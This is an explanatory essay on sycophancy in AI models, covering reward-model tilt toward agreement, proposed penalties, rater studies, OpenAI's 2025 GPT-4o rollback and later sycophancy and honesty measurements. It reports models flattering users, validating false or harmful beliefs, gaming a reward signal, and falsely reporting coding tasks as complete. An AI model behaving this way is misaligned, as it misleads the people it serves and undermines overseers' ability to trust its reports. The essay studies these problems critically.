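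For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to correct it. The reward models gave the agreeing answers the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. The proportion was similar for all three models, so using a bigger one didn't reduce it.

On the remaining 60–70% of prompts, the scores favoured correction, so optimisation should make a model less sycophantic there. The researchers tested both predictions with best-of-N sampling, in which the model generates N answers and the reward model picks the best. With N = 10, an answer with the very highest score becomes 10 times as likely as before, while one with a median score becomes about a fiftieth as likely. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the scores favoured agreement and fell on the others.

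This was a fairly easy test to pass, because the same reward model sorted the prompts into two groups and picked the answers. But the answers came from a different language model, and the average gap predicted the direction even though best-of-N selects from the top of the range, where averages can be misleading.

The same language model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning with PPO than before it. This could happen even if most prompts favour correction, because the agreement rate of a model that agrees 30% of the time has more room to rise than to fall. Suppose 35% of prompts favour agreement by 60 to 40 and the other 65% favour correction by the same margin. With β = 0.2, the agreement rate would rise from 30% to 76% on the first group and fall from 30% to 5% on the second, leaving the overall rate at about 30%. If slightly more prompts favoured agreement, or if the same prompts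 favoured it more strongly, the model would become more sycophantic overall.

Some of the measured tilt toward agreement may reflect tone. The instruction to support the user also produced more encouraging answers, which a reward model might score higher for reasons other than agreement, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. A few prompts were also poor tests of false belief. In one, the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is no false belief to correct.

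### How far raters favour agreement

Agreement is often the right response, so a preference for it isn't necessarily a bias. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in three sets of human comparisons. An AI grader decided whether the user's claim was valid and rated each answer on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test items.

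| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Win rate of the more agreeable answer, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's comparisons | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The first two win rates are close to the 60% in the worked example, but they cover all claims, and much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human comparisons do not simply teach models to flatter. They acknowledge that a reward model might still learn from deserved agreement that agreement in general is good, and then also reward agreement with users who are wrong. They didn't train any models on the data to test this.

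The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. When users made mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's voters chose the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries and slightly preferred less agreement. Arena's voters favoured agreement less on valid factual claims, where the difference was 14.2 points. The bias therefore depends on who is judging and what they are judging, so "human preference" is too broad a name for the cause.

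### People who rate replies to their own prompts

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might prefer agreement. Raters may find an agreeing answer more supportive or less embarrassing for the user, even if they don't share the user's belief. Raters who do share the belief may prefer the agreeing answer because they think it is correct. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when people rate replies to their own prompts, since someone who states a mistaken belief usually holds it. The researchers call this setup "author coupling" and conjecture that it makes models more sycophantic, but they haven't tested the idea.

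An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that people who hold a false belief prefer the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and other people prefer it 30% of the time. If believers rate replies to their own prompts, agreement wins 80% of comparisons. If the raters are instead a random sample of the public, 30% of whom hold the belief, agreement wins only 45%. With β = 0.2 and a base policy that agrees 30% of the time, training on the believers' ratings would produce a model that almost always agrees, while training on the random sample's ratings would produce one that agrees about 14% of the time. Independent raters would help much less with a common misconception. If 60% of the public held the belief, agreement would win 60% of comparisons and the model's rate of agreement would rise to 76%, as before.

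The conjecture matters because product feedback is almost always author-coupled. The person who presses the thumbs-up button, leaves a heart or returns the next day is the person who asked the question, as is the voter on Chatbot Arena. But OpenAI's contractors ranked many answers to prompts that customers had written. If author coupling has a large effect, the judgements that companies can collect for almost nothing, like the user ratings behind OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update, are also the most likely to reward sycophancy.

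Paid raters can also judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves, as Meta's raters did for Llama 2. But a rater who makes up a prompt for work may not believe what it says, so paid raters should favor agreement less than real users do.

The gap between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment is in the direction the conjecture predicts, but it is weak evidence because the two projects also differed in their instructions, raters and candidate answers. A proper test would have one group write prompts and rate the answers, have another group rate the same answers, and train a model on each set of ratings.

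#### What flattery does to people with a real dispute

The best evidence on how users react to sycophancy about their own lives comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026). They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

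Three experiments with 2,405 participants then measured the effects. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own for eight turns with a chatbot set up to be either non-sycophantic or sycophantic at a rate typical of commercial models.

Participants in the sycophantic groups became more certain that they were in the right, by 25% in the live chats and by 43% and 62% in the imagined disputes. They were less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour, by 10% in the live chats and by 21% and 28% in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Their judgements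 of the dispute did not differ significantly between warm and neutral replies, or between replies they believed a person had written and those they believed an AI system had written.

Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher for quality, and in the live chats, those who talked to the sycophantic model were 13% more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues call this a preference, but separate groups rated the two kinds of reply, so no participant chose between them. Ratings can still be roughly compared with choices. In the live chats, the sycophantic replies scored 0.46 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale, and the reported margin of error implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings were roughly normal, a random participant from the sycophantic group would give a higher rating than a random participant from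 the other group about 59% of the time.

The experiments don't support the author-coupling conjecture. Sycophantic replies gained 0.64 and 0.90 points for quality when participants imagined a dispute, but only 0.46 points when they discussed their own. However, the participants who imagined a dispute had to take the user's side, so they weren't independent raters. The imagined disputes also involved different conflicts and conversations from the real ones.

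Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement only with disapproval, because they found that people often took would-be neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of being told off, and tactful disagreement might lower ratings less. All the participants lived in the United States, and the study measured what they intended to do after a single session, so it is unknown whether they went on to apologise.

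### Can the bias be corrected?

Quan Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that sycophancy is a structural feature of training on preferences and that no amount of preference data can eliminate it. A choice between two answers, he says, reduces everything a person values to one bit, which still reflects agreement with the user because agreement usually goes together with quality. He wants developers to rely more on what people reject, such as false statements or instructions for making weapons, because rules against these are separate and can be checked one at a time.

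More of the same preference data won't reduce sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues derive the tilt towards agreement for a reward model with unlimited data, so it isn't a sampling error that further comparisons would average away. Different data could help, because the same training reduces sycophancy if raters favour correction over agreement consistently enough. Best-of-N sampling reduced it on most of the prompts they tested.

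#### Charging for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing sycophancy is

$$\lambda = \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. They prove that, among all models that are no more sycophantic than the base policy, the resulting one is closest to ordinary RLHF in KL divergence. In the worked example the penalty is ln 1.5, or 0.41, which exactly cancels the raters' tilt and leaves the rate of agreement at 30%. A developer who wants to go below the starting rate can charge more, and a penalty of 1 would bring it down to about 2%.

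They haven't trained a model this way, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who found that subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

The penalty is difficult to apply correctly because it requires a detector that can tell both whether an answer agrees with the user and whether the user is wrong. If the detector recognised agreement but not error, the assistant would learn to dispute true statements. For example, suppose a model agrees with a correct claim 90% of the time, and its reward is otherwise the same whether it agrees or disagrees. With β = 0.2, a penalty of 0.41 for agreeing would reduce that rate to 54%. A model might also learn to agree in ways that the detector misses, such as mentioning only the facts that favour the user, which would be another form of over-optimisation.

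For factual questions, a developer can use known answers to build a detector for unwarranted agreement. A quarrel between friends has no known correct answer, so researchers can use a Reddit community's verdict instead, though it reflects that community's norms.

#### Changing who judges

With independent raters, people would no longer judge replies to their own prompts, but developers would have to pay for judgements that users provide free. The raters would still share common misconceptions, and some would still prefer the kinder answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend drawing raters from a wider population, then checking separately how often the data reward agreement with valid claims and with invalid ones. A developer could give less weight to comparisons in which raters preferred unwarranted agreement. Someone would again have to decide which claims are invalid, but only once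 for each comparison and before training begins.

A cheaper correction uses the reward model that a developer already has. Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to choose among several candidate answers in a conversation where the user explicitly asked for truthful ones. The chosen answers were more truthful than those chosen without the request. So the reward model could already be used to detect some of the sycophantic answers that it would otherwise have rewarded.

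#### Replacing approval with rules

Quan Cheng cites Sharma and colleagues for the claim that Claude is less sycophantic than other assistants, but their results are a poor basis for it. Claude 1.3 wrongly conceded on 98% of questions, and GPT-4 was the most robust when users suggested wrong answers. Cheng also offers Anthropic's Constitutional AI as a model for his approach, but the method as first published still used human preferences for helpfulness, so it isn't a clean test of rules against preferences.

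Written rules can reintroduce the bias toward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring guides for 20 desirable qualities, including empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony included an instruction for the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". This is the kind of prohibition Quan Cheng recommends, and it directly requires sycophancy.

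The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, with an AI judge applying either one of these guides or a guide that favoured the opposite quality. After 1,000 steps, models trained for the quality agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, against 36.9% for models trained for its opposite. The gap was positive for all 20 qualities and was still growing, up from 1.1 points after 250 steps. But the researchers had picked qualities they thought likely to cause trouble. When they chose 20 at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it, so AI feedback doesn't inevitably encourage agreement. A developer can also read a scoring guide and delete a bad line, which is much easier than finding a bias spread across a million votes.

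Low rates of sycophancy are possible. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 commercial and open models the same prompts designed to invite agreement, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models near the low end. The comparison doesn't show which training methods made the difference, and a model with a low rate on these prompts might do worse on others. A trained model's rate also depends on what else is in the prompt. Placing a short profile of the user before the question raised the rate in every model, by 7 points on average, but by 21 points in GPT-4o Mini and only 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus.

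The evidence therefore suggests that sycophancy can be fixed, at least for beliefs that someone can check. It is harder to fix than many other faults (the AI agents that searched for remedies to ten alignment failures made the least progress on this one), and every correction needs information that users' approval doesn't contain. A company also has a reason to hesitate, because if people react to its assistant as they did in the live chats, removing the flattery will lower the quality ratings and make users less inclined to return, and both would count as losses in an A/B test.

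## What companies did when user metrics and judgement disagreed

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users in an A/B test had liked it, but some of the staff who tried it by hand had thought something was wrong with it. Three days after the release, OpenAI began withdrawing it because it flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

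### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o went through five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For each update, researchers tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in a single model. They trained that model with several rewards at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

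Before a release, OpenAI ran automatic tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company calls a "vibe check". Safety tests could stop a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Tests for hallucination and deception served mainly to track progress. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two answers and how they used the model. None of these checks was designed to measure sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged it.

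The April model did well on most of the automatic tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, these testers were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough complaints and internal data to know that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that come before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

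OpenAI states firmly that it added the new reward and had no sycophancy test in its release process, but it is less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" is that several changes, including the use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination. It believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and says user feedback probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The account describes no experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

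Nathan Lambert thinks the sycophancy was partly ordinary over-optimisation. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), he infers that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this model was too easy to exploit. He also quotes John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when people judge replies to their own prompts.

Willison thinks the biggest mistake was letting automatic tests and A/B results overrule the testers' vibe checks. But the decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to consider, and nearly all of them were good. The testers could offer only a vague unease as a reason for concern. A sycophancy test would have turned that unease into a number that people could argue about. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, so cost can hardly explain why OpenAI's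 release process lacked one.

### Return rates and the version called HH

OpenAI's account leaves out what "liked" meant in the A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for their *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Engineers had made many candidates for the April update and tested a handful on users. The winner was known internally as HH. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

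By then, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023, and recalls some colleagues asking why it mattered whether people used the product. OpenAI later bought the measurement company.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees told the *Times* that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag it. Both could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review, but the employees' version makes the launch harder to excuse. The *Times* is also firmer about the cause, reporting that the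 teams who examined HH found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the reporters that the company wants to help users "thrive and reach their goals", and that it tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. That is often a fair inference, since people abandon useless software, but it is wrong when users return for the flattery.

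In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This would help only if the long-term measure distinguished satisfaction from attachment. HH had done well on both immediate reactions and daily returns, so tracking users for longer might not have exposed the fault. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappiness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse, but either way heavy use is poor evidence that a product is doing someone good.

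### Flattery, coldness and a new goal for daily users

The rollback restored a model that was still sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

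In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide before taking his own life that April, sued OpenAI. *ChatGPT Is Just Too Dangerous for Teenagers* (Olson, 2025) describes seven more suits filed in one week in November. In one, Jacob Irwin alleges that ChatGPT's praise for his theory about travelling faster than light helped push him into a psychotic episode. By late November OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits. The claims in all these suits are allegations, and a court would have to decide how much the chatbot contributed to each harm.

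OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu. The new model was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. A team from Common Sense Media and Stanford University found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Many users disliked GPT-5. Surge AI, the human data vendor, describes a swift backlash from people who found it stiff and robotic, and some told OpenAI they felt they had lost a friend.

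In mid-October Altman wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems, so ChatGPT could be friendlier again and customers could choose personalities such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update released on 3 October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65–80%, by the company's own measure. OpenAI had already announced the choice of personalities in April, when the complaint was too much flattery, so it was not purely a concession to people who missed GPT-4o.

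That same month Turley declared a "Code Orange". Four employees with access to the company's Slack told the *Times* that he had warned of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and written that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals, including a 5% increase in daily users before the end of the year. That goal gave staff a reason to worry about lost warmth only two months after OpenAI had released a less flattering model, though it does not mention flattery, and a company can also attract users with a faster or more capable model.

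In November OpenAI told developers that it would withdraw chatgpt-4o-latest from its API on 16 February 2026, according to a report collected in Ground News' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. OpenAI had not yet announced when it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

#### A later disagreement between tests

After the April episode, OpenAI promised to treat personality, deception and similar problems as reasons to stop a launch, even when A/B tests looked good and the evidence against the model was only a proxy measure or a tester's opinion. That promise still left room for judgement in August 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced the model that paying ChatGPT users had been using. In simulated conversations with adversarial users, 90.1% of its messages complied with the company's self-harm policy, down from 96.7% for its predecessor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the release's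 safety report, calls the fall statistically significant. It adds that live experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and that OpenAI would keep investigating why the two kinds of test disagreed.

The live experiments checked for bad answers as well as popular ones, so they were better evidence than the 2025 A/B test. The simulated conversations were also deliberately difficult, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how often the model fails in ordinary use. Still, OpenAI released the model before it could explain why the live and simulated results differed, and live experiments are most likely to miss failures in rare, dangerous conversations.

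### Whether sycophancy has fallen

Sycophancy has fallen on tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on their own models. Research comparing several generations of models, or models from many companies, has not found a steady decline.

To train GPT-5, OpenAI had a grader score how sycophantic the model's answers were and used the score as a reward. On a fixed set of conversations, the average score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model, a drop of 64%, and to 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. In early A/B tests, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published 15 weeks after the April update. Staff had started work on sycophancy tests before that update, but the company still made rapid progress once it had a score to train on, which supports the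 cheap-checking view.

Using similar scores for training and testing risks over-optimisation, and GPT-5 may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that OpenAI's grader detected. The live measurement used a random sample of real answers, which makes a narrow success less likely, but neither result would include forms of sycophancy that the graders missed.

Anthropic reports a similar improvement. The Opus, Sonnet and Haiku versions of Claude 4.5 scored 70–85% lower for sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1 on its automated audits, according to the fact-check *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026). The fact-check adds little independent support because it summarises Anthropic's claims about its own products.

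OpenAI's more recent reports on ChatGPT's default models make the trend in sycophancy harder to follow. The safety sections of the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) give no sycophancy score, and the August 2026 report lists no sycophancy section. Both instead report on emotional reliance, or whether a model encourages people to depend on it. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with the emotional reliance policy in 96.1% of messages and its predecessor in 98.9%, a difference that OpenAI does not count as a regression. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an improvement over Sol. These results don't show whether the models agree too readily with a business plan or a mistaken belief. OpenAI may still test for that internally, as it promised in 2025.

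#### What researchers found

*The Granularity Gap* (2026) compares three generations of Google's Gemini models. Average sycophancy rose from 1.43 in Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 in Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in Gemini 3.0, which was not significantly different from the Gemini 2.0 score. The rise was statistically reliable but small. In a random pair of answers, one from each of the first two generations, Gemini 2.5's answer was only 19 percentage points more likely to be the more sycophantic of the two than the less sycophantic. The increase was concentrated in particular models and types of question, so a company that watched only the average could have missed much of it.

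*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plots models' sycophancy against their release dates. Every model gave more considerations in favour of the user's view than against it. The earliest models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones. Since 2024 the trend has been slightly upward but not statistically significant (p = 0.136). The researchers also deliberately made some chatbots more sycophantic, but these did not polarise people's choices, so the harm Cheng and colleagues found in personal disputes may not extend to every kind of decision.

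These findings are consistent with the companies' figures. GPT-5's improvement is relative to GPT-4o, which was notorious for flattery, and an industry average can hide one company's progress. The tests also measure different behaviour. For example, an assistant can stop calling bad ideas brilliant and still list more reasons for a plan than against it.

TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports five small, informal tests of whether ChatGPT flatters its users. ChatGPT refused to accept that people use only 10% of their brains, even when the journalist claimed to have researched the subject, and it advised her not to quit a secure job to build an app. But it agreed with "part of that" when she said social media made people happier, and replied "Broadly, yes" when she said in a new conversation that social media made them lonelier. It also judged her intelligence "clearly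 above average" from a short chat. These tests prove little, but they do show why users disagree about whether ChatGPT still flatters them.

#### The price of a quick fix

Asking a model to be accurate reduces sycophancy, but it can also make the model cold. *FIGS* (2026) reports tests of eight recent models in long conversations, first with an ordinary system prompt and then with one that told them to put accuracy first. With the ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. The accuracy prompt made every model less sycophantic and every model colder. The increase in coldness was statistically significant for five of them:

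| Model | Cold responses, ordinary prompt | Cold responses, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5.5% | 41.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.9% | 15.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.8% | 12.8% |

The complaints about GPT-5 may therefore have had a real basis, even though OpenAI changed that model through training and not only through its prompt. But a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, cited in *Pander Score* (2026), found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. A model could in principle disagree kindly, as a considerate person can. However, a company could make its assistant needlessly harsh if it measures only sycophancy, or bring the flattery back if it responds only to complaints about harshness.

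### Whether companies gain from flattery

One reading of this history is that competition will keep rewarding flattery, because a company that removes it loses users to one that doesn't. Futurism's *Paper Finds That Leading AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT and Claude Remain Incredibly* reports that Cheng and colleagues call this a "perverse incentive", because the feature that does harm also increases use. The choice of HH and the alarm in October about a safer model that wasn't connecting with users both fit this reading.

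Lambert calls the flattery a training and evaluation error, though many well-respected people he knew thought it was intentional and that OpenAI had withdrawn it only because of the reaction. He says the people who train models' behaviour at leading companies told him retention "isn't remotely on their radar". Even if that is true, return rates can influence a model after those people have finished their work, because the product team sees the A/B results and helps to choose among finished candidates.

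Suppose that a company tests five candidates for each update, that they differ by chance in how much they flatter users, and that flattery has a correlation of 0.5 with return rates. The highest of five random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the candidate with the highest return rate would on average be about 0.58 standard deviations more flattering than the mean. If each update built on the last and the candidates always varied by the same amount, five updates would add about 2.9 standard deviations of flattery without anyone intending it.

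The example leaves out everything else a company considers. OpenAI compared only candidates that had already scored well on intelligence and safety, and a sycophancy test at that stage could remove the most sycophantic ones. An A/B test also yields far less information than the millions of scored answers in reinforcement learning, so it has little influence on any single update. Its influence is greater if companies update their assistants often and always favour the version that people return to.

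On the other reading, flattery is bad for business once people notice it. Within two days, the public exposed faults in HH that OpenAI's tests had not exposed. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Anyone who sees the same praise given to hundreds of bad ideas knows it is worthless, but the users in the A/B test presumably saw mostly their own conversations, where a single compliment may seem deserved.

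Competitors can also use candour as a selling point. The Tom's Guide article *Claude Opus 4.8 just proved AI is finally growing a backbone* presents that model's willingness to contradict people as a reason to prefer it to ChatGPT. Candid models can also do well in user votes. Claude Opus models held the top places in Arena's text and coding rankings soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, and some Claude models had been among the least inclined to agree inappropriately in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests.

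Public reaction works best against flattery that is absurd enough to share. It led OpenAI to withdraw HH within days, but GG, which was also sycophantic, went back into service with much less outcry. Lawsuits may discourage the subtler kind, since a plaintiff can show a court months of conversations. But they come much later than A/B test results, which a company has before launch. The first major suit was filed about four months after Adam Raine's death. Concern about reputation and liability has clearly pushed OpenAI to act on sycophancy, but it hasn't stopped the company from setting targets for daily use.

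### Consumer and business products

If customers' incentives matter this much, assistants sold to businesses should flatter less than those sold to the public. A firm that pays for an assistant to review a contract loses money when it approves a bad clause, and the person who chooses the product is often not the person being flattered. Little published evidence tests this directly. OpenAI's separate figures for free and paying users of GPT-5 don't distinguish businesses from the public, because many individuals pay for ChatGPT. According to the fact-check that summarises Anthropic's results, both companies gave their improvements to all users, so businesses did not get a more candid model than the public.

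Work tasks provide indirect evidence, since the equivalent of flattery there is a false report that the job is done. OpenAI gave GPT-5 impossible tasks in training and rewarded it for admitting it could not complete them. The reasoning version then deceived users in 17% of difficult coding tests, compared with 47% for the older o3 model, and in 11% of tests with a broken browsing tool, down from 61%. In a later coding test, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. These are large improvements in a kind of honesty that business customers value. But OpenAI knew in advance which tasks were impossible, which made false reports easy to detect, so easy checking may explain the improvement as much as demand does.

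A better comparison has been possible since August 2026, when OpenAI began using different versions of GPT-5.6 in ordinary ChatGPT conversations and in its work products, Codex and ChatGPT Work. Giving both versions the same sycophancy test would show whether the one for everyday chat agrees with users more readily. No such result appears to be public, and a difference could have other causes, since the chat version is also a month newer.
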